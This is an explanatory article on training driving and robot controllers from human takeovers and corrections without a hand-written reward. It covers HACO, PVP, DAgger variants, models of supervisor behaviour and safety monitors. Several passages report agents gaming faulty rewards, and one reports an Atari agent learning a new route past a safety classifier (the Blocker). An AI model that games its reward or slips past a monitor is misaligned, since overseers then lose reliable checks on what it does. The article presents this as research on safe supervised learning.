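# Learning control from human takeovers and corrections without a hand-written reward

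## What it means to train a controller from takeovers

Learning from takeovers trains a controller, usually a neural network that drives a car or moves a robot arm, while a person watches it work. When the controller errs, the person takes over, acts in its place and then hands control back. A learning algorithm adjusts the controller using the record of who did what and when control changed hands. No engineer writes a formula that scores the behaviour. The approach draws on reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error against a numerical score, and imitation learning, in which it copies a person.

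*Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) describes a training run of about 50 minutes using a method called HACO, short for Human-AI Copilot Optimization. A person sat with hands on a steering wheel while a network drove a car in the simulator MetaDrive, on roads with moving traffic, cones and warning triangles. When the car was heading into danger, the person pressed a paddle beside the wheel, steered and braked until the danger had passed, and then let the network drive again. The run lasted 30,000 time steps, and the person was in control for about 8,300 of them. That share, 28 per cent, is the *takeover rate*. After training, the network drove alone on roads that it had not been trained on and reached its destination in 83 per cent of attempts.

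This run illustrates most of the field's terms. At each step the network receives a *state*: the car's speed, heading and steering angle, its distance from the road edges, directions to the destination, and 240 distance readings like those of a laser scanner. It responds with an *action*, a setting of steering, accelerator and brake. The rule that turns states into actions is the *policy*, and π(a|s) is the probability that it picks action a in state s.

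In ordinary reinforcement learning an engineer also supplies a *reward*, a number r(s,a) for each step, and the algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected total. Most algorithms multiply later rewards by powers of a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, so the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. Li and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. The *value function* Q(s,a) estimates this discounted total for a car that takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. This is useful because the penalty for a crash comes after the bad steering that caused it. A good value function gives that steering a low value before the car hits anything.

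*Temporal-difference learning* estimates Q without waiting for the drive to end. After each move from state s to a next state s′, the algorithm compares Q(s,a) with the target r(s,a) + γ max Q(s′,a′), where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and shifts Q(s,a) towards that target. Over many repetitions, a crash penalty spreads backwards, one step at a time, to the actions that led to it. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2023) keeps this update but removes r. The update can still pass values backwards, but it no longer has a source for them, since a Q of zero everywhere satisfies the equation. In this family of methods, the takeovers supply those values.

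### Why engineers want to avoid writing the reward

Driving is harder to score than it looks. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience and effects on everyone outside the car, all of which a reward function has to combine into a single number. Passengers, manufacturers, regulators and pedestrians would weigh these items differently. The weights also depend on context, such as the region and the weather (*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

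Knox and colleagues examined published reward functions for driving. For nine of them, they could compute the total reward for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and for a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the higher total to the car that crashed.

Some invented numbers show how this comes about. Suppose a reward gives one point per metre and takes away 100 for a crash, and the trip is 1,000 metres long. Crashing halfway earns 500 − 100 = 400 points, and staying parked earns none. Raising the penalty to 600 brings the crash down to −100, below parking. That repairs the ranking and not much else. If a share p of trips arrives safely, driving and staying parked tie when 1,000p − 100(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 1/11. On this reward, a car that arrives more often than once in eleven attempts ought to be on the road. Knox and colleagues ran this second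 test as well, and none of the nine rewards required safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards hardly apply.)

A practical argument for lenient rewards is that an untrained controller penalised heavily for every collision may earn the most reward by never moving, and then it learns nothing. Knox and colleagues reply that starting with a better policy, or increasing the penalty on a declared schedule, solves this problem without misstating the task.

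An agent can also exploit a faulty reward. In a common case, the agent is rewarded for progress and learns to move in circles, collecting the reward repeatedly without ever arriving. Knox and colleagues found no such blatant exploitation in the driving literature, and they suspect this is because designers tune rewards by trial and error. All eight research teams that described their design process had done this, adjusting the reward until the car's behaviour looked right. Human judgement of behaviour was therefore already influencing training through the weights in the reward formula, and a takeover supplies the same judgement more directly.

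The other objection is that a controller that learns by trial and error makes errors along the way. Among the learners with a hand-written reward that Li and colleagues tested, the one closest to HACO in success rate had about 2,768 collisions during training, against about 30 in the supervised runs. It also trained for a million steps. The gap in collisions per thousand steps is therefore much smaller, roughly 2.8 to 1.0, but on a real road the total is what matters.

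### What a person's actions reveal

The *supervisor* is the person who watches the system, and an *intervention* is anything the supervisor does to interrupt it. Several kinds of human data are called feedback, and they carry different information.

A *demonstration* is a complete performance of the task by a person. It contains a reasonable action for every state the person passed through, but it doesn't cover states that a competent driver never gets into. A policy that copies demonstrations will eventually make a small error and drift towards the verge. It then faces a view that no recording contains, so its next action is likely to be worse. *Distribution shift* is this difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy meets when it acts by itself. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online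 Learning*, explain that the resulting mistakes can grow with the square of the length of the task. Li and colleagues had about an hour of recorded expert driving with a 98 per cent success rate, but the policy that copied it reached its destination in 1 per cent of test drives. The test roads were also new, so distribution shift may not account for the whole drop.

In a *takeover*, the supervisor assumes control in a situation that the policy has led the car into. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a rally car that starts to skid off the track: the expert takes over, recovers it and returns control. The takeover is taken as a sign that the situation was bad, and the long stretches without one as a sign that the rest was good enough, but both inferences can be wrong. People react late, so the mistake may have come before the step at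 which control changes hands, and a supervisor who does nothing may approve or may have looked away. Outside the laboratory, consistency is a further problem. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) rejects interactive imitation learning for its driving function on the ground that average drivers will not intervene consistently enough.

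The *correction* is the set of actions the supervisor performs during a takeover. It shows one way to recover from trouble but little about how to avoid it. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A policy that copies the driver learns to brake at the last moment, when it would be better to learn to avoid the situation. The supervisor may also know more than the policy can. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) includes this difference in its notation, where the person acts on the full state of the world and the policy acts only on an observation of it. If the person braked for something the sensors miss, nothing in the policy's observations will explain the recorded correction.

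An *emergency stop* ends the run. It shows that the supervisor did not want the run to continue, but not what the system should have done. Luo and colleagues mention a navigation robot that learned from stops alone, by predicting the states in which a user would halt it and avoiding them. Stops are natural in simulation, where the next attempt begins at once. Li and colleagues object that nobody can instantly end and reset an episode in the real world, and a car at speed still needs a driver.

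### The mixed behaviour policy

During training, the car's path results from the network and the person together. Li and colleagues write the combination as

$$\pi_b(a\mid s)=\pi_n(a\mid s)\,\bigl(1-I(s,a)\bigr)+\pi_h(a\mid s)\,G(s),\qquad G(s)=\int I(s,a')\,\pi_n(a'\mid s)\,da'.$$

Here s is the current state and a is the action the car carries out. π_n is the learner's policy (n for novice), and π_h is the supervisor's policy, the probability that the supervisor would choose a in state s. I(s,a) equals 1 if the supervisor would override action a in state s, and 0 otherwise. G(s) is the probability of a takeover in state s, calculated by adding up the learner's probability over every action a′ that the supervisor would override. π_b is the *behaviour policy*, which produces the data.

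The agent's action stands unless the supervisor overrides it, in which case the supervisor's action replaces it. Suppose a car is approaching a cone, and the car's network would hold its lane with probability 0.6, swerve with probability 0.3 and brake with probability 0.1. The supervisor would override the car only if it held its lane, and would brake instead, so G(s) = 0.6. The car then swerves with probability 0.3, brakes with probability 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7, and never holds its lane.

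Researchers differ mainly over the switch. Ross and colleagues use a weighted coin toss at each step to choose whether the expert or the learner acts. Kelly and colleagues let the person decide, and model that decision as depending only on the state. In their model, the person is in control whenever the car is outside the set of situations that the person considers safe. Peng and colleagues use a learner that always picks the same action in a given state, which reduces the formula to a choice between that action and the person's. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, make both the switch and the human policy depend on recent history. They had found in a pilot study with eight participants that people tend to step in after progress has stalled for a while, a pattern that a function of the present state and action cannot express.

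A policy can do well under π_b and still fail when the person is gone and only π_n is left. Even if it heads for the verge at every opportunity, it can travel a good route under π_b because the person keeps correcting it. Li and colleagues saw a policy learn to rely on its supervisor in this way when they removed the penalty for interventions from training.

### Three meanings of "without a reward"

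Researchers who say they train without a reward can mean quite different things. In the strictest case, training uses no reward-like number. DAgger, the algorithm of Ross and colleagues, and its descendant HG-DAgger are supervised learning methods that adjust the policy until its actions match the expert's. They measure only the size of the mismatch and don't estimate what will follow from an action.

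Other methods derive the number from the interventions. Luo and colleagues assign −1 to the step just before an intervention and 0 to every other step, then run a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Peng and colleagues train the value function directly, with a target of +1 for the person's action and −1 for the action it replaced. The result is a *proxy value*, which is learned from human choices without a task reward. Peng and colleagues describe the method as reward-free, which is fair in that nobody wrote a formula for good driving, but somebody did decide that an overridden action is worth −1, and training optimises that number as it would any other.

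The loosest usage allows a *success signal*, a yes-or-no mark at the end of an attempt. Teegavarapu and colleagues work close to this setting. Their robots learn from a sparse task reward, which gives no feedback for most of an attempt, and receive a bonus for steps taken under human control. Someone still has to define success, but that is far less work than deciding how to weigh comfort against speed at every step. A success signal also suits plug insertion better than driving, because a car can reach the right address after driving badly.

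Learning theorists use nearly the same phrase, *reward-free exploration*, for a separate problem. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) introduced this problem, in which an agent first explores without a reward and must gather enough data to compute a near-optimal policy for any reward function it is given later. The paper's bounds on the number of exploratory episodes do not transfer to learning from takeovers, because no supervisor takes over during exploration and a reward function is supplied afterward.

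### From DAgger to reward-free methods

DAgger (2011), short for Dataset Aggregation, addressed distribution shift by letting the learner act, recording which action the expert would choose in the states it reached, and retraining on all the data gathered so far. This is awkward for a human expert, because commands that take effect only some of the time feel like a faulty steering wheel. In 2019, Kelly and colleagues therefore presented a method that gives the expert uninterrupted control from takeover to hand-back. They tested it on a real car among simulated obstacles, where the expert turned the wheel to take control and pressed a button to return it. In a parallel line of work, which includes ThriftyDAgger, the robot requests help in unfamiliar or risky states. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, still divides the field into expert queries, robot-gated requests and human-gated takeovers.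 In 2020, Spencer and colleagues began to learn from whether the expert intervened as well as from the correction itself. HACO in 2022, followed in 2023 by the methods of Peng and colleagues and of Luo and colleagues, introduced reinforcement learning with numbers derived from takeovers. Later systems, such as Q-OIL, combine takeovers with task rewards again. HIL-SERL, according to *UniIntervene++* (2026), stores human corrections both with the demonstrations and with the robot's own experience.

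## Collecting takeovers: when people step in and how good their corrections are

Every method in this line of work assumes something about how the supervisor behaves. HG-DAgger treats corrections as correct actions, so it needs people who perform well once they have control. Luo and colleagues assign a reward of −1 to the step just before an intervention, so their method needs people who step in promptly after a mistake and otherwise leave the system alone. If people behave differently, the algorithm still runs but learns from wrong labels.

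The same assumptions affect how researchers test algorithms. A training run with a person can take most of an hour, so researchers do most development with a *simulated supervisor*, a program that decides when to interrupt the learner and what to do while in control. An algorithm that does well with this program may do badly with people who interrupt at different times.

### Three rules for when a supervisor steps in

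The simplest program compares the learner's action with an expert's. Write Q\*(s,a) for the value function of a well-trained expert policy, a\* for the action the expert would choose in state s, and δ for the loss that the supervisor tolerates. Then

$$I(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } Q^*(s,a^*)-Q^*(s,a)>\delta,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With δ = 0.1, the supervisor lets through an action that loses 0.05 in value and overrides one that loses 0.2. Luo and colleagues used a rule like this to simulate supervisors.

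Korkmaz and Bıyık, in *MILE*, soften the threshold into a probability. They also allow for the fact that a person usually has to decide before seeing what the robot does next:

$$P(\text{takeover}\mid s,a_h)=\Phi\Bigl(Q(s,a_h)-\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\hat\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\bigl[Q(s,a')\bigr]-c\Bigr).$$

Here a_h is the action the person would take, and π̂ is the person's idea of how the robot behaves, so the second term is the value the person expects from leaving the robot alone. The constant c is the effort of taking over. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability. If c = 1, a person who expects to do only as well as the robot takes over with probability 0.16. An expected advantage of 1 raises this to 0.50, and an advantage of 2 raises it to 0.84. The paper's example is a robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a countertop. A person is more likely to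 step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, because a collision would do more damage.

Teegavarapu and colleagues look at recent history instead. They use V\*(s), the expert's value for being in state s, as a measure of how close the robot is to finishing, and compare it with the value k steps earlier:

$$\Delta_t=V^*(s_t)-V^*(s_{t-k}),\qquad P(\text{takeover at } t)=\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if } \Delta_t<\delta,\\ \beta & \text{if } \Delta_t\ge\delta,\end{cases}$$

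with α the higher of the two probabilities. Suppose a gripper hovers above a can, making small movements that are each nearly as good as the best one. Under the first two formulas a takeover is unlikely at any step. Under this one, with δ slightly above zero, it becomes likely once k steps have passed without progress.

As written, all three formulas need a value function, which in simulation usually comes from an expert trained with a reward, as do the expert's corrections. *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) let people decide when to interrupt a simulated robot, but an expert program then supplied the correction. That program learned from hand-written rewards, and the one for lifting a cube gives a weight of 0.3 to reaching the cube and 0.7 to raising it. Research on avoiding hand-written rewards can therefore still depend on one through the simulated expert.

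Korkmaz and Bıyık tested their formula with ten people aged 20 to 28, who supervised a real robot arm as it tried to fit an octagonal block through a matching hole. Participants intervened around 30 to 40 per cent of the time, so a predictor that always answers "no takeover" would be right 60 to 70 per cent of the time. The formula beat both that predictor and a neural network trained on earlier interventions. They acknowledge that the formula uses only the current state, although a person may, for instance, let the robot fail in a recoverable way before taking control. Their simulated experiments are weaker evidence because the simulated supervisor followed the same formula that their learning algorithm assumes, which gives the algorithm an advantage over its competitors.

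### How eight people intervened

Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded eight people as each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks from Robomimic, a set of robot manipulation benchmarks. All eight were familiar with operating robots remotely. They watched two camera views and took over with a SpaceMouse, a small knob that moves the gripper in three directions. HIL-SERL, the learning algorithm, kept updating the robot throughout. The 24 runs produced about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 transitions, or single steps from one state to the next, and people controlled the arm for about 40,000 of those transitions. To score what people did, the researchers trained an expert for each task and used its value functions.

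The value of the robot's current action was a poor predictor of when people took over. The ratio Q\*(s,a)/Q\*(s,a\*) was nearly the same at steps where they took over as at steps where they did not. Takeovers instead followed steps where V\* had levelled off or fallen, and this held for all eight participants. The paper describes them as intervening when they judged the robot to be failing or making too little progress. If the briefing described intervention in those terms, it may have encouraged this pattern.

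Their corrections were also worse than their demonstrations. The tasks reward only success, so an action that leads to success n steps later has a value of about γⁿ. A logarithm to base γ recovers the number of steps, and dividing by the expert's number gives a score:

$$\frac{n(s,a)}{n(s,a^*)}=\frac{\log_\gamma Q^*(s,a)}{\log_\gamma Q^*(s,a^*)}.$$

The expert scores 1 by definition, while demonstrations averaged 1.91 and corrections 3.16. Where the expert needs 20 steps, those averages correspond to about 38 and 63 steps. Measured from start to finish, 83 per cent of takeovers made slower progress than the expert would have, and 30 per cent left the robot further from success than before. The person's action had a higher value than the robot's in only 52 to 70 per cent of corrections.

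The study also found that, in the same states, the finished policy chose different actions from the human corrections, with values at least as high. Yet the people and the finished policies both succeeded in roughly 70 to 80 per cent of attempts. The researchers attribute the difference in actions to different strategies that earn the same reward, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. A supervisor cannot see which strategy the robot is developing and may correct it towards another. But a learned value function is most reliable in situations like those the expert met in training, so it could give a low score to a sound grasp from a side the expert never used. Some of the corrections that count as poor may therefore only reflect a different strategy.

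Corrections can also teach behavior that nobody intended. Drivers in the HACO experiments usually rescued the car by slowing it down. Each correction was reasonable, but together they taught the cars to favor slowness. Li and colleagues found that the trained cars drove slowly and often gave way at intersections.

### How well simulated supervisors stand in for people

Teegavarapu and colleagues fitted the progress formula to their recordings, using one setting for all people and tasks. The best fit had k = 9 and δ = −0.158. Because the threshold is negative, V\* has to fall, not just level off, before a takeover becomes likely. With γ = 0.99, a drop from 0.50 to 0.34 corresponds to going from about 69 steps short of success to about 107. That looks more like dropping the can than hovering above it, so "stalled progress" is a loose name for what the fitted formula detects.

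They then compared three simulated supervisors on recordings that they had held back from the fitting.

| Simulated supervisor | Predicted takeovers that people really made | Real takeovers that it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Progress over recent steps | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Value of the current action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Random, at the human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |

The progress formula does best on both counts, yet more than four in five of the takeovers it predicts did not happen.

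A simulated supervisor can mistime individual takeovers and still be useful, provided it puts learning algorithms in the right order. To test this, the researchers had four people supervise six algorithms on two tasks, 48 runs in all, and ranked the algorithms by final success rate. They repeated the exercise with each simulated supervisor and compared the orders by Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

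where n is the number of algorithms and d is the difference between an algorithm's two ranks. Identical orders give ρ = 1. The progress-based supervisor reproduced the human order exactly, and the other two agreed with it less well. Random supervision flattered HIL-SERL, while the supervisor that judged single actions flattered HG-DAgger. All three made their corrections with a half-trained policy that succeeded in about 50 to 70 per cent of attempts, so the differences came from timing.

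The test was small, with six algorithms, two tasks and four people, and four other people could easily have produced a different ranking. Swapping two neighbours in the order would still leave ρ at 0.94. Three of the six algorithms were also closely related: the researchers' own Q-OIL, Q-OIL without its copying term, and a version of Q-OIL that gives no bonus for human control. HIL-SERL and RLIF both failed to learn in the steps available, so their relative order means little.

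The simulated supervisor's skill also affects how algorithms compare. When Teegavarapu and colleagues used a supervisor that always succeeded, most algorithms learned quickly, and HG-DAgger, which copies corrections, was competitive. As the corrections got worse, HG-DAgger and the other competing algorithms fell behind Q-OIL. Tests with a flawless supervisor therefore overstate how well methods that copy corrections perform when the supervisor is less skilled.

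### Delay, fatigue and inattention

People are inconsistent about when to step in, even when they watch the same failure again. Zhang and colleagues collected 100 videos of failures by π₀, a general-purpose robot control model, on 52 tasks. Two operators watched each video five times and marked when they would intervene. For both, over half of the interventions differed in timing by more than 10 frames, or a third of a second. For the less consistent operator, 13 per cent differed by more than 100 frames, or 3.3 seconds. The repetition may account for some of this, since someone who has already seen a failure can mark it earlier the next time. The figures also measure how much an operator's timing varies, not how late it is, so an operator who was always two seconds late would score as perfectly consistent.

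At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 metres a second. If the supervisor reacts a third of a second late, the car travels another 4.6 metres, roughly its own length. If the delay is 3.3 seconds, it travels 46 metres before the brakes begin to work. Both delays come from people watching robot arms on video, and a driver with hands on the wheel may well be faster.

Delay also attaches the label to the wrong action. MetaDrive advances in steps of a tenth of a second, so an intervention that comes one second late falls ten steps after the mistake. By then the network may already be steering back to safety, in which case the algorithm records a good action as the mistake. Li and colleagues blame this mismatch for a failure in one of their own tests, where the network received a fixed penalty of 1 for a takeover and the trained car stayed at its starting point. HACO avoids the problem by making the penalty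 small when the network's action and the person's point in nearly the same direction. Zhang and colleagues suspect that late or inaccurate interventions also explain why RLIF learned poorly to insert a USB plug, a task that needed precision and in which the operators' view was partly blocked.

MetaDrive runs at ten steps a second. A formula in which the supervisor decides afresh at every step therefore assumes ten judgements a second for the whole session. No one supervises like that, so it is unsurprising that a formula with some memory fits people better.

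Inattention does damage that is harder to spot. Peng and colleagues treat a step without a takeover as one that the person accepted, and they list the need for constant attention as a limitation of their method. The safety analysis by Li and colleagues similarly requires that, in every state, the supervisor's probability of letting an unsafe action through stays below a small number κ and their probability of performing one stays below another small number ε. Neither team measured how these error rates change as a person tires. Both kept sessions to about an hour and had participants rest for at least three hours afterwards, so their results describe fairly fresh supervisors. A safety driver on a full shift would be a harder test. Systems that request takeovers reduce how much people have to watch, but people still need time to respond.

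### How often to take over, and with what

Li and colleagues had some people supervise HACO by taking over rarely and driving a long stretch each time, and others by taking over often and briefly. Frequent takeovers produced a policy that reached its destination in 83 per cent of test drives, compared with 40 per cent for rare ones. The result for rare takeovers appears to come from a single run, so the size of the gap is uncertain. HACO's design explains part of the gap. The algorithm assigns a cost only at the first step of a takeover, so a few long takeovers give it few costs to learn from. This reason for favouring short takeovers would not apply to an algorithm that simply copies corrections.

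A steady policy may be easier to supervise than one that varies its actions at random. Peng and colleagues asked five students, all licensed drivers with video-game experience, to rate four methods from 1 to 5 after training with them. On the stress question, where a higher score means more relaxed, their own method PVP (Proxy Value Propagation) scored 4.7 and HACO scored 2.3. HACO's policy varies its actions at random and PVP's does not, which Peng and colleagues give as a reason for the difference. But the ratings compare whole algorithms, and other differences can also affect stress, such as whether the car keeps forgetting what its supervisor has taught it. IWR, a copying method that gives extra weight to corrections, scored 4.5, which is too close to 4.7 to distinguish with five people. HG-DAgger, another copying method, scored 3.2.

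A separate experiment in the driving simulator CARLA comes closer to isolating the effect of randomness. With a randomly varying policy, PVP's success rate fell from 73 to 20 per cent, and people had to supply 12,300 steps of control instead of 6,600. They reported that the car oscillated, which made it hard to respond when it suddenly headed for the side of the road. However, the random version also used a different learning algorithm, so randomness may not explain the whole drop. When Peng and colleagues removed the randomness from HACO, its success rate also fell, from 40 to 20 per cent. Removing randomness seems to help PVP, but the evidence does not support it as a general rule.

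They also compared three control devices in MetaDrive, with 40,000 training steps for each combination.

| Device | Method | Steps under human control | Crashes in training | Success alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | PVP | 10,300 | 12 | 81% |
| Wheel | HACO | 21,200 | 42 | 36% |
| Gamepad | PVP | 7,400 | 21 | 92% |
| Gamepad | HACO | 28,400 | 55 | 0% |
| Keyboard | PVP | 14,600 | 76 | 86% |
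| Keyboard | HACO | 19,200 | 130 | 14% |

The wheel gave the fewest crashes with both PVP and HACO, and the keyboard gave the most. The best device for the final policy depended on the algorithm. People tend to push a gamepad's stick to its limits, so their corrections contain extreme steering and braking. Extreme values are rarer with a keyboard because it changes the steering in small increments. PVP, which keeps its learned values within bounds, could still learn from the gamepad corrections, whereas HACO, which does not, failed completely.

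Most of these figures come from single runs, and such runs can differ widely. HACO reached 36 per cent here after 40,000 steps with a wheel, while Li and colleagues had reported 83 per cent after 30,000 steps, also with a wheel. The two papers used different training settings and different sessions with people, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap was due to the supervisor.

A simpler control may be better for robot arms, even if it can do less. Teegavarapu and colleagues limited the SpaceMouse to moving the gripper and opening or closing it, with no rotation, so that people could intervene in time and more consistently. For two-arm tasks, they used a pair of leader arms that mirror the robot's movements while it works by itself, so the supervisor can take hold of them at any moment and continue from the robot's current position.

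## Protecting people while the system learns

A supervisor who takes over too late gives the learning algorithm a badly timed label and, on a real road, can let someone get hurt. The protection a supervisor provides depends on how often the system attempts something dangerous and how reliably they stop it.

### What a watching supervisor can guarantee

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, call an accident *locally avoidable* if a change of course just beforehand would prevent it. For example, a supervisor can keep a car that is drifting towards a kerb on the road by turning the wheel in time. A supervisor who judges only the next action can prevent only accidents of this type. If a car enters an icy bend too fast, it may leave the road whatever anyone does next. Preventing accidents like this requires a supervisor who recognises a mistake long before its consequences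 appear.

Even locally avoidable accidents leave some risk. Let p be the probability that the policy attempts a dangerous action during one episode, meaning one attempt at the task. Let m be the probability that the supervisor misses the danger, and l the probability that a supervisor who notices it reacts too late. If each episode contains at most one dangerous action and episodes are independent, then

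$$P(\text{harm in } N \text{ episodes})=1-\Bigl(1-p\,\bigl[m+(1-m)\,l\bigr]\Bigr)^{N}.$$

The square bracket is the chance that a dangerous action gets past the supervisor. Suppose p is 0.01, which is roughly how often a trained agent attempted a forbidden move in one of Saunders and colleagues' experiments. Suppose also that a fairly attentive supervisor has m = 0.02 and l = 0.05, which are invented values. The bracket is then 0.069, so the risk is about 1 in 1,450 in a single episode and 50 per cent over 1,000 episodes. To reduce the risk over 1,000 episodes to 1 per cent, the supervisor could let through only one dangerous action in 1,000.

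It is hard to show that anyone is that reliable. A supervisor who has stopped 120 dangerous actions out of 120 may have a true failure rate of up to 2.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 dangerous actions with no failures, and collecting those on a public road would be too dangerous.

The formula also treats the policy and the supervisor as independent, which they probably aren't. As the policy improves, the supervisor has less to do and may pay less attention. If p falls tenfold to 0.001 but the share of dangerous actions that get past the supervisor rises from 7 to 30 per cent, the risk over 1,000 episodes only halves, to 26 per cent.

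### A classifier in place of the supervisor

Saunders and colleagues ran an early and careful test of whether an agent can learn without a single catastrophe. Their agents were rewarded with the scores of three Atari games, but the supervisor alone decided which actions to forbid. In Pong, the agent had to keep its paddle away from the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it had to avoid shooting its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it had to avoid losing a life on the first level. Each catastrophe could be avoided by changing only the actions just before it, so the supervisor didn't need to be good at the games.

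For about four and a half hours, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent chose a catastrophic action, the researcher substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The team then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to recognise the actions the researcher had blocked. They set its threshold to block doubtful actions too, because missing a catastrophic action is worse than losing a little learning to a false alarm. The Blocker then replaced the researcher, and the game ran at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

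Unsupervised agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Supervised agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also worked for agents of other designs, including one trained to seek out the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, deaths fell fifty-fold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but at the lower rate an agent would still die 1,600 times in 16 million frames.

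An earlier Blocker for Road Runner had failed more badly. A player who dies at the right moment in this game repeats the first level and collects more points there than a beginner would on the second. The Blocker stopped the usual way of exploiting this loophole, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the Coyote. This position looked unlike the Blocker's training examples, and the death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut deaths by a factor of 20.

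The agent didn't need any information about the Blocker to learn to get past it. It tried many actions, some got past the classifier, and those that earned points became more frequent. Removing the task reward would remove this incentive, but a policy trained to avoid takeovers has a similar one. If a classifier decides when to take over, any dangerous state it misses counts as a success for the policy.

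Saunders and colleagues also tested whether a penalty could replace blocking. The agent first trained under a supervisor who blocked every catastrophe. After that, it could carry out catastrophic actions but received a large penalty for them, which in Pong and Road Runner exceeded any score it could earn. The agent never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the cause was *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses what it has learned about situations it no longer encounters. Long after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing the forbidden move still varied between one in a billion and 0.3. When the researchers switched learning off, attempts fell from 0.012 to 0.003 per episode. A long record without incidents is therefore a poor reason to withdraw supervision while the policy is still changing.

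The human time needed to train a Blocker is

$$C=t\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where t is the time a person takes over one observation, ρ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and N_cat is the number of catastrophes that the Blocker needs as examples. For Pong, this gives 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. Had the agent been that careful from the start, Saunders and colleagues calculate, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which an agent may need 100 million frames just to reach all the relevant rooms, they expect supervision to take at least a year.

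With real vehicles, starting from a policy that already drives well protects people during training, but it makes examples of danger scarce, so a replacement for the human supervisor takes longer to train. Saunders and colleagues suggest letting agents look for catastrophes in simulation, or calling the supervisor only when danger is near. They add that a program deciding when to call must never overlook a new type of catastrophe.

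### Letting a program decide when to hand over

In *human-gated* control, the person decides when to take over and has to watch all the time. In *robot-gated* control, also called agent-gated, a program monitors the policy and decides when to call the person or a backup controller. How robot-gated control affects safety depends on whether anyone still watches between calls.

Suppose the program's trigger misses 10 per cent of dangerous actions, and the person it calls, who has been doing something else, responds too late to 20 per cent of calls. Then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 28 per cent of dangerous actions get through, about four times the 6.9 per cent that get past the attentive supervisor in the earlier example. If instead the supervisor keeps watching and the trigger activates a backup controller that always responds in time, a dangerous action gets through only when both the supervisor and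 the trigger fail. The share falls to 0.10 × 0.069, or 0.7 per cent. This assumes that their failures are unrelated, which is doubtful in fog, for example.

*Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes an earlier design in which a classifier detects unsafe states and hands control to a backup policy learned from demonstrations. The backup can take over without delay, but demonstrations contain few of the emergencies it has to handle.

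SafeDAgger (Zhang and Cho, 2016) uses a classifier to predict whether the learner's action would differ from the expert's by more than a set amount. If so, the expert drives. If the classifier misses a danger, the learner keeps control, and the missed state is left out of the new training data because the algorithm collects new expert labels only where it predicts disagreement. Disagreement is also an imperfect measure of danger, since a small difference in steering can be fatal beside a cliff while a large one may be harmless on an empty road.

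Other systems ask for help in unfamiliar situations. EnsembleDAgger trains several networks and calls the expert when their proposed actions vary too much. ThriftyDAgger combines such a novelty test with an estimate, learned from a success signal, of the risk of not reaching the goal. It also aims for a rate of help requests set in advance, and this target does not rise when the road is more dangerous.

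*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) shows how EnsembleDAgger's novelty test can fail. In one simulated drive, the car in front suddenly turned right and the expert saw a need to intervene, but the variance between the networks stayed below the threshold because the networks all output similar wrong actions. ThriftyDAgger's risk estimate might have caught this case, but if neither test triggers a call to the expert, the learner keeps driving.

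Their own method, AIM, scores how likely a person would be to override an action. The target is −1 for the person's recorded action, and +1 for the learner's action in the same state if the two differ enough. A temporal-difference update carries high scores back to earlier states, so that a call can come before the mistake. AIM calls the person when the score exceeds

$$\beta=\text{the }(1-\delta)\text{ quantile of the scores in the learner's recorded states},$$

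with δ = 0.05. By construction, 5 per cent of those states score above β. The threshold therefore ranks states without saying how dangerous any of them is. If 10 per cent were dangerous, even a perfect ranking would put only half of them above the line. The person does stay in control after a call until the two actions agree, so supervision covers more than the states that trigger it.

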